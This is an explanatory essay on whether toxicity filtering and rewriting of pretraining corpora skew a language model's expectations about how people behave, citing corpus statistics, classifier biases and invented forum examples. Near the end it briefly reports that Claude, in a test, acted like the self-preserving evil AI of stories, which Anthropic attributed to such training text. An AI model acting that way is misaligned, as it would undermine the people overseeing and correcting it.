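# Do sanitized training corpora distort a language model's picture of how people behave?

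## What is removed or rewritten, and what the model learns from text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its abilities come from a training corpus, a collection of web pages, books, code and forum posts that can run to trillions of words. Most of what the model can predict about people rests on what people wrote there, and some of that writing is hostile. Many developers delete part of the hostile text before training, mainly to keep their models from producing more of it, and some researchers have begun to rewrite it as civil text. Both practices sanitize the corpus, which may make a model more polite. Whether sanitizing also makes the model misjudge how people speak and act depends on what leaves the corpus and what stays.

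In a hypothetical thread on a town's web forum, a shopkeeper writes that she has lost a third of her customers because of the new bicycle lane. A neighbor replies that she is an idiot who could not sell water in a desert, and she tells him to go to hell. Then somebody else posts the council's count of parking spaces before and after the lane was built.

If the developer leaves the page in the corpus unchanged, the model trains on the insult, the retort and the parking figures in the order people wrote them.

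When a filter removes text, the result depends on whether it deletes whole documents or single sentences. A document filter deletes the entire forum page, including the parking figures. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, describes a filter that deletes single sentences. On the forum page, that filter might delete both hostile messages and leave a shopkeeper who complains and a stranger who answers with numbers. It might also delete only the insult, and then she tells someone to go to hell for no visible reason.

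Rewriting the thread keeps the dispute about the bicycle lane but removes the neighbor's insult and the shopkeeper's retaliation. He now doubts that the lane is to blame, and she answers that she sees it differently. Other rewriting removes less. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to rewrite harmful web pages as over 100 billion tokens of explanatory text. One of their examples starts from a web page with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and ends as a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynching was. A model trained on that text still encounters the cruelty, though described by someone who deplores it. A model trained on the civil bicycle-lane thread never encounters the insult, so there is no reason to expect the two kinds of rewriting to have the same effect.

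Tagging adds a warning to a passage without changing its words. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in flagged passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. When the model generates text, software can steer it away from continuations in which the marker becomes likely. Because the original text stays readable, tagging is an alternative to sanitizing and is included here mainly for comparison.

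### Pretraining, post-training and base models

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average penalty, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, which may differ from those in life. If people answer an insult with an insult in 30 of 100 otherwise similar threads, the best prediction for that reply is 30%. Some researchers also suspect that a model predicts better by inferring who is writing. According to this hypothesis, described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), traits,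 values and style persist across one person's writing, so a model that has inferred a writer's temper from his first message can better predict his second.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, train it on human preferences between answers, or reward it for completing tasks. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but it shapes the voice the model uses with users. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections into pretraining documents. They say the model learns what the world is like from the documents and what the assistant values from the reflections.

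A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. It has no settled role as an assistant and continues whatever text it is given, such as a recipe or a forum quarrel. Base models show the effects of a corpus most clearly. Most people use only post-trained models, and if one of those predicts that every neighbor will be reasonable, the tendency could have come from pretraining or post-training.

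### Toxicity scores, word lists and quality filters

Most filters for hostile text rely on a toxicity score. The usual definition of toxicity, which *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) repeats, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The score comes from a classifier trained to predict the labels that people gave to a large set of online comments. The best-known classifier is Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) explains that Perspective's scores reflect whether annotators found profanity, insults, threats or attacks on identity in a comment, and that they run from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). A score of 0.9 therefore indicates a high probability that readers would object to the text,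 not how vile it is.

Perspective's limits on query speed make it impractical for scoring billions of pages, so developers train models to imitate it. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one trained on 320,000 labeled examples. On 50,000 web documents, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's, which is close agreement, though the two still differ on many individual pages.

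A filter removes all text that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose the neighbor's insult scores 0.85 and the shopkeeper's retort 0.6. A sentence filter set at 0.9 keeps both, one set at 0.7 deletes only the insult, and one set at 0.5 deletes both. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. In *Dolma*, a threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the web text, and one of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The stricter threshold gave better results on standard tests, but the project chose the looser one because it needed the text.

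Word blocklists are cruder. The best-known case is C4, a cleaned 2019 snapshot of the public web archive Common Crawl. Its original version left out every page that contained even one entry from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words". Such a filter ignores context, so it can remove a clinic's page for a single anatomical term and keep the remark about selling water in a desert. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for phones, still uses the list's German and English versions, but drops a text only when more than 0.5% of its words are profane, so as to spare pages with a stray curse.

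Quality filters do a different job from safety filters, though people often confuse the two. A typical quality filter compares each page with text that its makers consider good, such as Wikipedia or books, and drops pages that look too unlike it. Newer ones sort more finely. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 bands of quality. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher text quality than the rest, and that books scored high on both toxicity and quality. Developers sometimes combine quality and safety in one filter. *CuraWeb* (2026) rejects any page that falls short on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. This rule cut a collection of 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion, but the drop can't be attributed to safety alone.

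Quality filters remove much more text than toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over the same samples of Common Crawl, looking only at text that named identifiable people. The C4 word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of sentences, depending on the gender and origin of the people named, and Perspective removed barely 0.1%. A quality filter modeled on Wikipedia removed 11% to 17%, and one modeled on pages that Reddit users had linked to removed 33% to 45%. A developer who doesn't filter for toxicity may still lose many forum quarrels to a quality filter, because they do not read like Wikipedia.

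### How common sanitizing is

In the early years, most developers filtered for quality but not for toxicity. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models with data collected between 2018 and 2022. All 17 had a quality filter, but only four (T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM) had a toxicity filter.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta says it left out some sites with a lot of personal information but did no additional filtering, and gives three reasons. Without more filtering, the model would be usable for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech. Meta would also avoid the "accidental demographic erasure sometimes caused by over-scrubbing", because filters also remove harmless text about minorities. Finally, the chat version would need fewer examples to learn safe behavior. Meta acknowledged that, as a result, nobody should deploy the base models without substantial safety training. It did not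 argue that a filtered model would misjudge people, though its first reason is close to that argument.

There is little public information about filtering for many later models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found toxicity classifiers in those for Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning. They found no mention of filtering harmful text in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral, among others. The developers of those models may have filtered heavily or not at all, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the leading models learned from sanitized text.

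Among developers who do publish their methods, removal is common but usually light. *Apertus* (2025), on a Swiss open model, drops the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, rather than using a fixed cutoff. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on Portuguese models, and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a Hindi one, set aside documents with a toxicity score above 3 and publish them as a separate collection for research. The Hindi collection holds 498,892 of 83.6 million documents, or 0.6% of the documents but 1.7% of the tokens, because the flagged pages were on average nearly three times as long as the others.

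Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters. The company filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, scrubbed personal data, and left detection of specific harms for future work. The report does not name insults or threats among its categories. Rewriting is best documented in research models. Maini and colleagues trained one with 1.7 billion parameters, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reuses their rewritten and tagged data.

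Estimates of how much hostile text there is to remove vary with the method used, even for the same corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured C4 with a list of toxic terms and with a classifier that labeled a whole document toxic if it contained one toxic sentence. The classifier's figure was several hundred times the word list's. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used GPT-4 Omni to check three million pages for five kinds of harm.

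| Corpus | Measured by | What counts | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | *What's In My Big Data?* | a match with a list of toxic terms | 0.01% |
| C4 | *What's In My Big Data?* | a classifier flags at least one sentence | 5.75% |
| C4 | Mendu and colleagues | the page promotes one of five harms | 2.1% (hate and violence: 0.3%) |
| FineWeb, a newer filtered web corpus | Mendu and colleagues | the same | 3.9% (hate and violence: 0.3%) |
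| Common Crawl | Mendu and colleagues | the same | 4.1% (hate and violence: 0.2%) |
| Llama 2's English text | *Llama 2* | average score of all lines is 0.5 or more | about 0.2% |
| Sample of Dolma 3 | Minder and colleagues | harm score of 3 or more out of 5 | 4.7% |

The larger figures overstate the amount of hostility. Over half of the toxic share of Common Crawl is sexual content. In the Dolma 3 sample, Minder and colleagues had a stronger model recheck 975 documents that the classifier had placed in the most severe class. It confirmed 2.7% and rated 61% benign, including safety data sheets and source code. The hate-and-violence figures measure hostility more closely, but they cover material such as racial propaganda and targeted harassment, and probably not an ordinary quarrel about a bicycle lane. GPT-4 Omni also caught only 61% of hate-and-violence pages in a hand-labeled test.

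Mendu and colleagues also counted pages that discuss hatred and violence without promoting them, such as news reports and history. These pages outnumber the toxic ones by six to one in Common Crawl and by more than eleven to one in FineWeb. A precise filter would keep them, so a model could still learn that people do terrible things to each other, but it would have fewer chances to learn how two angry neighbors talk.

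### Four parts of a picture of human behavior

"A picture of how people behave" covers at least four things, and a model can get some of them right and others wrong.

Recognition is the ability to tell that a text or act is hostile or manipulative when shown it. *Test question: which message in the bicycle-lane thread is an insult?*

Overall rates concern how often people do something across all situations. *Of 1,000 comments on a town forum, how many contain an insult?*

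Conditional rates concern how often they do it in a given situation. *When a neighbor insults a shopkeeper in public, how often does she insult him back?*

Propensity is how readily the model produces hostile text itself. *When it continues an ordinary thread, how often does it write an insult?*

The two kinds of rate are tied by simple arithmetic. The overall rate is the sum, over all situations *s*, of how common the situation is times how often people are hostile in it:

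P(hostile) = Σ P(*s*) × P(hostile | *s*)

On a hypothetical forum, 2% of messages follow an insult. Half of the messages that follow an insult are hostile, compared with 1% of the rest, so the overall rate of hostility is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2%. On a second forum, 2% of messages are hostile regardless of what came before. A model could have the right overall rate for both forums and still underestimate hostility after an insult on the first by a factor of 25, if it predicted 2% instead of 50%.

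A corpus can also keep all its hostile words but lose the information about how often people respond to them in particular ways. The *Dolma* project tried several ways of arranging Reddit discussions and got the best test results by making each comment a separate document. It also dropped comments under 500 characters. A 600-character insult can survive both steps, but the reply no longer follows it, so the model can't learn from that exchange how people respond to insults.

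In a base model, propensity and expected rates are nearly the same, because the model writes by drawing from its own predictions. A researcher can have it continue the bicycle-lane thread 1,000 times and use the number of insults as a measure of both. Post-training can make them differ. An assistant that would never call anyone an idiot may still answer, correctly, that the neighbor probably will. A low toxicity score on the assistant's own writing therefore doesn't show how it expects other people to behave.

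## The argument that sanitizing distorts, step by step

The argument that sanitizing gives a model a false picture of people has five premises, and the conclusion needs all of them.

1. A model's expectations about people come largely from its corpus. This is false if matched models, trained on corpora with very different rates of hostile replies, predict the same rate.
2. The raw corpus contains usable evidence about how people behave. This is false if predictions learned from raw text come no closer to real conduct than predictions learned from sanitized text.
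3. Sanitizing changes that evidence systematically. This is false if filters and rewriters affect hostile and civil behavior in equal proportion, so that the rates stay the same.
4. Nothing later repairs the change. This is false if post-training, or a few examples in the prompt, bring the sanitized model's predictions level with those of an unsanitized one.
5. The remaining error matters for real tasks. This is false if the sanitized model does equally well at jobs that depend on predicting people, such as moderating a forum or forecasting how a dispute will end.

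The premise about raw text is the most doubtful, because raw web text is itself a poor sample of human behavior.

### How closely expectations follow the corpus

Training pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its corpus, so theory favors the first premise. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which is about factual errors and not about people, expresses the idea as a ratio of counts. If a cue *k* occurs C(*k*) times in the corpus, and *t* accompanies it c(*t*, *k*) times, the model starts from the expectation

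π(*t* | *k*) = c(*t*, *k*) / C(*k*)

In a forum quarrel, *k* could be an insult and *t* a retort. On this account, a model can follow a common pairing even when the details of the prompt favor a rarer one. A model trained on thousands of calm answers to insults might predict another calm answer, even from a shopkeeper the prompt describes as furious.

Research on color suggests that models can sometimes correct for skewed frequencies in their training text. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, because everyone knows it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention color less often for objects that have one typical color, and that models' predictions about color matched the skewed text more closely than they matched human perception. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested the much larger models PaLM and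 GPT-3, which overcame some of the skew seen in smaller models. A large model might likewise infer how insulted people behave from novels, advice columns and court reports, even after a filter has deleted quarrels on forums.

A language model can probably learn that something happens more easily than it can learn how often it happens. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that impossible events hardly ever appear in text, so models correctly give them low probabilities. Models have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, because people write at length about unusual events and leave ordinary ones unsaid. A model trained on sanitized text may therefore know that a shopkeeper could tell her neighbor to go to hell, but have a poor idea of how often shopkeepers do this.

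### Raw web text as a sample of behavior

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 to measure how the frequency of events in text differs from their frequency in the world. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "exhaled" 169,000 times, so anyone who took the counts at face value would greatly overestimate how common murder is. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles in the United States crashed about 650 times as often per mile.

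Those counts cover descriptions of events, but an insult posted on a forum is itself a hostile act, so the corpus records the act directly. The main problem with online speech is whose behavior the corpus records, and in what setting.

On Reddit, a small minority writes the worst comments. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) found that 3.1% of commenting accounts had posted at least one comment above a strict toxicity threshold in 18 months. These accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments, though fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic. Toxic comments made up 0.8% of the site's total, but 55.2% of accounts took part in a thread that contained one.

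In a corpus built from those threads, 3.1% of the accounts supply a third of the examples, because the corpus represents comments rather than people. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, show how easily human readers confuse the two. On average, participants thought that more than 40% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. In the first of three studies, they estimated such accounts' share of all comments fairly well, at 38%, but greatly overestimated how many people wrote them. A model trained on text that doesn't identify who wrote what could make the same mistake. However, reading Reddit may not have misled the participants, since the time they spent there made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

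The size of the hostile minority also depends on the severe-toxicity threshold, which is 0.9 for the 3.1% figure. When Lee and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, the share of accounts with at least one comment that met the threshold rose to 13.9% at 0.8, 20.6% at 0.7 and 33.1% at 0.5. The few accounts that post the most extreme abuse are therefore part of a much larger group that is sometimes rude.

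Toxicity is similarly spread across users on Twitter. In the two datasets of *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), 56% and 59% of users posted no toxic tweets. Among the rest, the many mildly or moderately toxic users together posted more toxic tweets than the few very toxic ones.

No single correction would fix the skew on every site. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, analyzed nearly 500 million comments and found that the most active users were the most toxic on Reddit, while the least active were the most toxic on Wikipedia. Giving heavy posters less weight would therefore make the Reddit sample less toxic and the Wikipedia sample more toxic. Even the Reddit pattern is uncertain, because the earlier study of toxic accounts found almost no correlation between how much an account posted and how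 toxic it was.

People may also be less restrained online than face to face. The psychologist John Suler called this the online disinhibition effect and attributed it to features such as anonymity, the invisibility of the other person and the delay between messages. According to *Online disinhibition mediates the relationship between emotion regulation difficulties and uncivil communication*, later research confirmed that many of these features increase incivility. Curse words make up 0.5% to 0.7% of the words people speak, but *Cursing in English on Twitter* found that they made up 1.15% of the words in about 51 million tweets. Many people swear without hostility, however, so the higher rate is weak evidence about how they treat each other.

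Surveys that ask about hostility directly find much less difference between online and offline hostility. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) reports eight studies with 8,434 participants and concludes that people who are hostile in political discussions online are equally hostile offline. In the first American sample, self-reported hostility averaged 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both settings, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.89. None of the four samples reported more hostility online than offline. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, those who were hostile online were also hostile offline.

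These results depend on people's own accounts of their behavior. Dolan (2026), in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*, describes a follow-up experiment with a dice game that suggested respondents were answering honestly. Bor acknowledged that the team had studied survey answers, not what people did online.

The amount of hostility people saw differed more between the settings. Bor and Petersen found that respondents witnessed attacks on strangers more often online than offline, at 0.34 against 0.28 in the United States and 0.38 against 0.17 in Denmark. Attacks on the respondents themselves were only slightly more frequent online. A quarrel at dinner has a few witnesses, while one on a public forum may have thousands, and a web crawler can copy the forum quarrel into a training corpus.

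Reconciliation leaves fewer written records than conflict does. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, from the blog Schneier on Security, points out that online flame wars stay in writing, while a phone call to make up does not. It compares this with surviving Latin. Cicero wrote 10% of it, and his work contains 70% of the surviving uses of the word "republic".

The evidence supports a modest version of the second premise. If the same people are hostile in both settings, raw text probably contains useful information about what provokes them and what they say. It is a much worse guide to how common hostility is.

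### When the filtered figure is closer

Filtering can improve an estimate. In an invented example, a corpus contains 100,000 replies, 20% of them hostile, but the true rate is 8% in the population the developer wants the model to describe. A filter deletes 90% of the hostile replies and, by mistake, 5% of the civil ones.

| | Hostile replies | Civil replies | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
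| Filtered corpus | 2,000 | 76,000 | 2.6% |
| Population of interest | | | 8% |

The raw corpus overstates hostility by 12 percentage points and the filtered corpus understates it by 5.4, so the filtered figure is closer. The filtered figure is also better under the logarithmic penalty used in training. When the true rate is 8%, predicting 2.6% adds about 0.038 to the average penalty, and predicting 20% adds about 0.055.

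As a ratio, though, the filtered figure is further off, since it is 3.1 times too low and the raw figure is 2.5 times too high. A website that hired moderators based on the raw figure would have two and a half times as many as it needed, while one that used the filtered figure would have less than a third of the number it needed.

The filtered figure was also closer to the truth only by luck. If the filter had deleted 67% of the hostile replies instead of 90%, the remaining corpus would have matched the true rate of 8%. If the true rate were above about 11.3%, the raw figure would have been closer in percentage points. The filter's effect on accuracy also depends on the population being estimated. For a moderator of the forum the replies came from, the true rate is 20%, and this filter makes the estimate much worse.

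Someone who argues that sanitizing distorts a model's overall picture of people has to say which people they mean, because a lightly filtered corpus could be a more accurate picture of the general public than the raw web is.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

Filtering can make a model more accurate about how often people behave a certain way overall, yet less accurate about how often they do so in a particular situation. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) examined more than 85,300 Twitter conversations and found that toxic tweets often came at the start or as the first reply. When the first reply to a toxic tweet was also toxic, the whole conversation tended to be more toxic. To learn that pattern, a model needs training data that includes the toxic tweet, the reply and the rest of the conversation.

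Removing toxic messages also affects more than a few fringe users. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that a significant fraction of Twitter users had posted something highly toxic, although most users' average toxicity scores were low. It concluded that moderation based on toxicity probably changes the overall makeup of online discussion. The paper is about moderation, but a filter that deleted the same messages from a training corpus would change it in the same way.

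Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 exchanges in which one person insults another, and half of them end in retaliation. If a filter deletes all of these exchanges, the model has little evidence about how people respond to insults. If a rewriter makes both sides of every exchange polite, the corpus gains 10,000 false examples of calm disputes, since each one really included an insult. If the rewriter softens only the replies, every insult is followed by a calm answer, and 5,000 of those answers are invented.

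Deleting the threads brings both counts in the ratio above, retaliations and provocations, close to zero. Softening only the replies leaves 10,000 provocations and no retaliations, which looks like strong evidence that people never retaliate.

A learner that only counts examples shows why this difference matters. With the threads deleted, it starts from the general rate of hostile replies in the filtered corpus, 2.6%, and gives that guess the weight of 20 exchanges. If it then counts 100 genuine provocations from elsewhere, perhaps novels and news reports, and 50 of them lead to retaliation, its estimate rises to 42%. A second learner starts from the same guess but also counts the 10,000 softened exchanges. After the same 100 genuine cases, its estimate is 0.5%, and it would need about 10,000 genuine cases to reach even 25%.

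Neural networks do not keep counts like this, and a large model might detect that the softened replies read oddly. But it should still be harder to correct false evidence, which new evidence has to outweigh, than to fill a gap, which new evidence can do fairly quickly. A model with a gap may also be appropriately uncertain, while 10,000 false examples support confident predictions. Experiments with rewritten text can show how strong this effect is in practice.

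Deletion can also create a false rate if the filter removes some outcomes more often than others. Suppose 5,000 exchanges end in retaliation and 5,000 end calmly, and the filter deletes 90% of the first group and 5% of the second. That leaves 500 retaliations and 4,750 calm replies. The remaining exchanges are all genuine, but the corpus now shows retaliation in 9.5% of cases instead of 50%.

How long a gap lasts may depend on what is missing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text related to biological threats durably kept that scientific knowledge out of models, but that filtering toxic text did not reliably prevent toxic behavior. Knowledge of how often people retaliate could resemble either case. A model may need particular records of quarrels to learn it, or may be able to learn it from many other kinds of text. The fourth premise, that nothing later repairs the change, is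 more plausible if the model needs those records.

### What the error could look like in use

If the argument is right, a sanitized model should predict too little malice when nothing in a situation points to it. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found an error of this kind in current models. In their main scenario, a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided, and either reports it or keeps quiet. People and models rated the physician's possible motives on a six-point scale.

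When the physician reported the fraud, the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 12B rated self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower than people did, and intent to harm or embarrass the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower. Four of Anthropic's Claude models showed the same tendency. Gemma also gave a physician who kept quiet lower ratings than people did on every motive, including concern for others, so the models' ratings were not simply more favorable to everyone.

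The difference was clearer in free text. In an earlier study, 201 people read about an insurance employee who discovers that colleagues have misled customers, and explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass the colleagues, depending on whether he reported it and to whom. Only 0% to 1% of Gemma's answers did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the figure for Gemma rose to between 55% and 93%. With a sentence about moving an armchair instead, it was between 0% and 7%.

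Gemma could therefore recognize a motive for revenge and use it in an explanation, but it almost never suggested one unprompted. Wu and Shi also used linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something. They found no sign that Gemma represented malice strongly without this showing in its ratings.

A corpus that contained too little malice could explain the result, but post-training could also have weakened the internal signal. The human answers show what people assume about whistleblowers, not the true rate, and people can be too cynical, as they were about Reddit accounts.

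Whether such an error matters depends on the task. It matters little for drafting polite letters, but a model that screens complaints for a hospital needs to consider that some complainants may be acting on a grudge. If the case file usually mentions the grudge, even that model may do well enough, and the fifth premise would fail for that task.

### The case for sanitizing

The simplest reason to sanitize a corpus is to make a model's output less abusive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers mixed text from the message board 4chan into the much cleaner C4 corpus. The base model became more toxic as they added more 4chan text. But after they steered the models away from toxicity, those trained with some 4chan text, up to a certain proportion, were less toxic than those trained on C4 alone. The benefit of a clean corpus is therefore clearest for base models and less certain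 for the assistants most people use.

Another concern is that models may absorb hostile attitudes. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who works on Claude's character, described a version of this concern on the podcast Hard Fork, in *Will ChatGPT Ads Change OpenAI? + Amanda Askell Explains Claude's New Constitution* (2026). Models learn from an internet where people complain that AI got a coding problem or math question wrong. Askell said a child in that position would become anxious and conclude that people cared only about how useful it was. She said that if she were a model reading the internet, she might feel "just always judged, you know, when I make mistakes".

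Askell was talking about hostility toward AI, not hostility between people. A toxicity filter would miss many of the complaints that concern her, since a user can say a model is bad at math without being rude. She also suggested a remedy other than sanitizing, which was to tell Claude about the comment section and reassure it that it helps many people.

Anthropic has since reported that it believes internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation led Claude to misbehave in a test (The Next Web, 2026). The test resembled the plot of many stories about evil AI, and Claude acted as the AI in them usually does. This text too was about machines, but a model could plausibly pick up contempt for a group of people in a similar way.

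Anyone who supports sanitizing for these reasons must accept much of the first premise. If a model can learn to be hostile from hostile text, it can probably also learn what to expect from hostile people. Post-training may make an assistant civil even if its training corpus keeps the quarrels from which it learned how other people behave.

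## What toxicity filters remove besides abuse

A toxicity classifier reacts largely to words and phrases that annotators disliked, so it can flag a text with no hostility in it and miss one meant to hurt someone. A filter could misjudge any of these invented messages from the bicycle lane forum.

| Feature | Invented message | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | "Damn good turnout last night, you beautiful bastards." | Deleted, though the writer is thanking friends |
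| Identity term | "We're the gay couple who run the bakery." | Deleted because "gay" often appears in abusive comments |
| Dialect | "They be closing that road every Sunday." | Deleted, though the sentence is ordinary African American English |
| Sarcasm | "Another bollard! The council are geniuses." | Kept or deleted, depending on whether the classifier was trained on similar jokes |
| Quotation | "He called me an idiot in front of my kids. I haven't opened the shop since." | Deleted, though the writer was the target |
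| News of violence | "A driver punched a cyclist outside the bank, police say." | Deleted, though the writer only reports the attack |
| Polite cruelty | "Nobody blames you, dear. Some people were never meant to run a business." | Kept, because no single word is offensive |

People disagree about some of these cases too. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), 49 annotators rated machine-written text using instructions adapted from Perspective's. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper found that sarcasm, news-style accounts of violence and quoted abuse often caused ambiguity. The instructions also didn't make clear how to rate rudeness toward Nazis, or a slur that members of a group use among themselves.

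### Dialect and identity terms

Some of the errors come from the people who label the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews this research. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them each tweet's likely dialect. In a 2022 study, Sap's team found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

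Perspective shows a similar gap. Welbl and colleagues found that it scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in "white-aligned" English, their term for varieties associated with white Americans. The tweets may have differed in content. But when a model continued tweets in each dialect, Perspective again rated the African American English group as more toxic, while human raters found almost no difference, with average ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on 100 samples per dialect.

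When an identity term appears often in a classifier's abusive training examples, the classifier treats the term itself as a sign of abuse. In text from Welbl and colleagues' standard model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all passages and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity. In text from a model the team trained on heavily filtered data, the word appeared in 30.2% of the passages scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 passages and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. The filtered model wrote less abuse, so mistakes probably made up a larger share of the passages Perspective still flagged.

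A toxicity classifier is a poor tool for evaluating its own filtering. Among passages that Perspective scored above 0.75, human toxicity ratings fell close to zero as detoxification grew stronger, while Perspective's average score stayed around 0.85.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call Perspective the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to exactly repeat measurements made with it. Using a large language model as the classifier does not eliminate false alarms. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that GPT-4o also labeled harmless comments toxic, including some without offensive terms.

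### What C4's word list deleted

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made the same way but without the word blocklist. The list was created to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocompletions. It removed 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that remained.

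The team sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics.

Of the identity terms the team checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in deleted documents. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list therefore mostly removed what it was meant to remove, but it also deleted many ordinary pages about gay people's lives.

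C4's blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a model trained on tweets, which may be less reliable on web pages. The published figures imply that African American English made up about 0.11% of documents without the blocklist and 0.07% with it, so most of its scarcity in C4 has other causes. C4's other rules may have contributed, since they drop lines without closing punctuation and pages that software can't identify as English with 99% confidence. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that more recent open corpora also often underrepresent and misrepresent the dialect.

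### Accounts of abuse

Mendu and colleagues call pages that promote a harm "toxic" and pages that only discuss it "topical". They tested Perspective on 491 hand-labeled web pages, flagging a page if any 500-character piece scored above 0.4. Of the pages Perspective flagged, 80% were toxic, but it caught only 51% of the toxic pages. Some misses are unsurprising, because the toxic pages included medical misinformation and guides to buying drugs, which Perspective was not designed to detect. But Perspective also caught only 55% of the toxic texts in a separate set limited to sex, hate, violence and self-harm.

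Mendu and colleagues then trained their own classifier, HarmFormer, on labels from GPT-4 Omni to tell pages that discuss harmful subjects from pages that are toxic themselves. It did well on sexual content, where 92% of the pages it flagged were toxic and it caught 88% of the toxic ones. For hate and violence, 59% of the pages it flagged were toxic and it caught 44% of the toxic ones. Across all categories, most of its false alarms were pages that reported an incident without endorsing it, such as a news story about one person's hateful remarks to another.

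Toxicity filters may also remove victims' testimony for the same reason. *Women’s Educating and Coping Strategies for Cultivating Supportive Web-Based Spaces* cites earlier research in warning that a moderation model could flag a person of color's post about experiencing racism as hate speech. A training filter with the same flaw would delete the post from the corpus.

Filtering out hostile text could lead a model to expect more retaliation than actually occurs, if the filter deletes testimony from people who were insulted but keeps some open quarrels. Many people who are insulted say nothing at the time, and a forum thread doesn't record their silence. The shopkeeper in the table stopped opening her shop, and the only evidence of that is her later message.

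### Hostility that passes through

Different filters delete different kinds of hostility. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison of seven filters, the C4 word list mostly caught sexual vocabulary. Its most frequent match was "dick", which is also a common name for men, and every sentence in the test mentioned a named person. A second list, based on the hate-speech lexicon Hatebase, most often matched "slave", followed by "married to".

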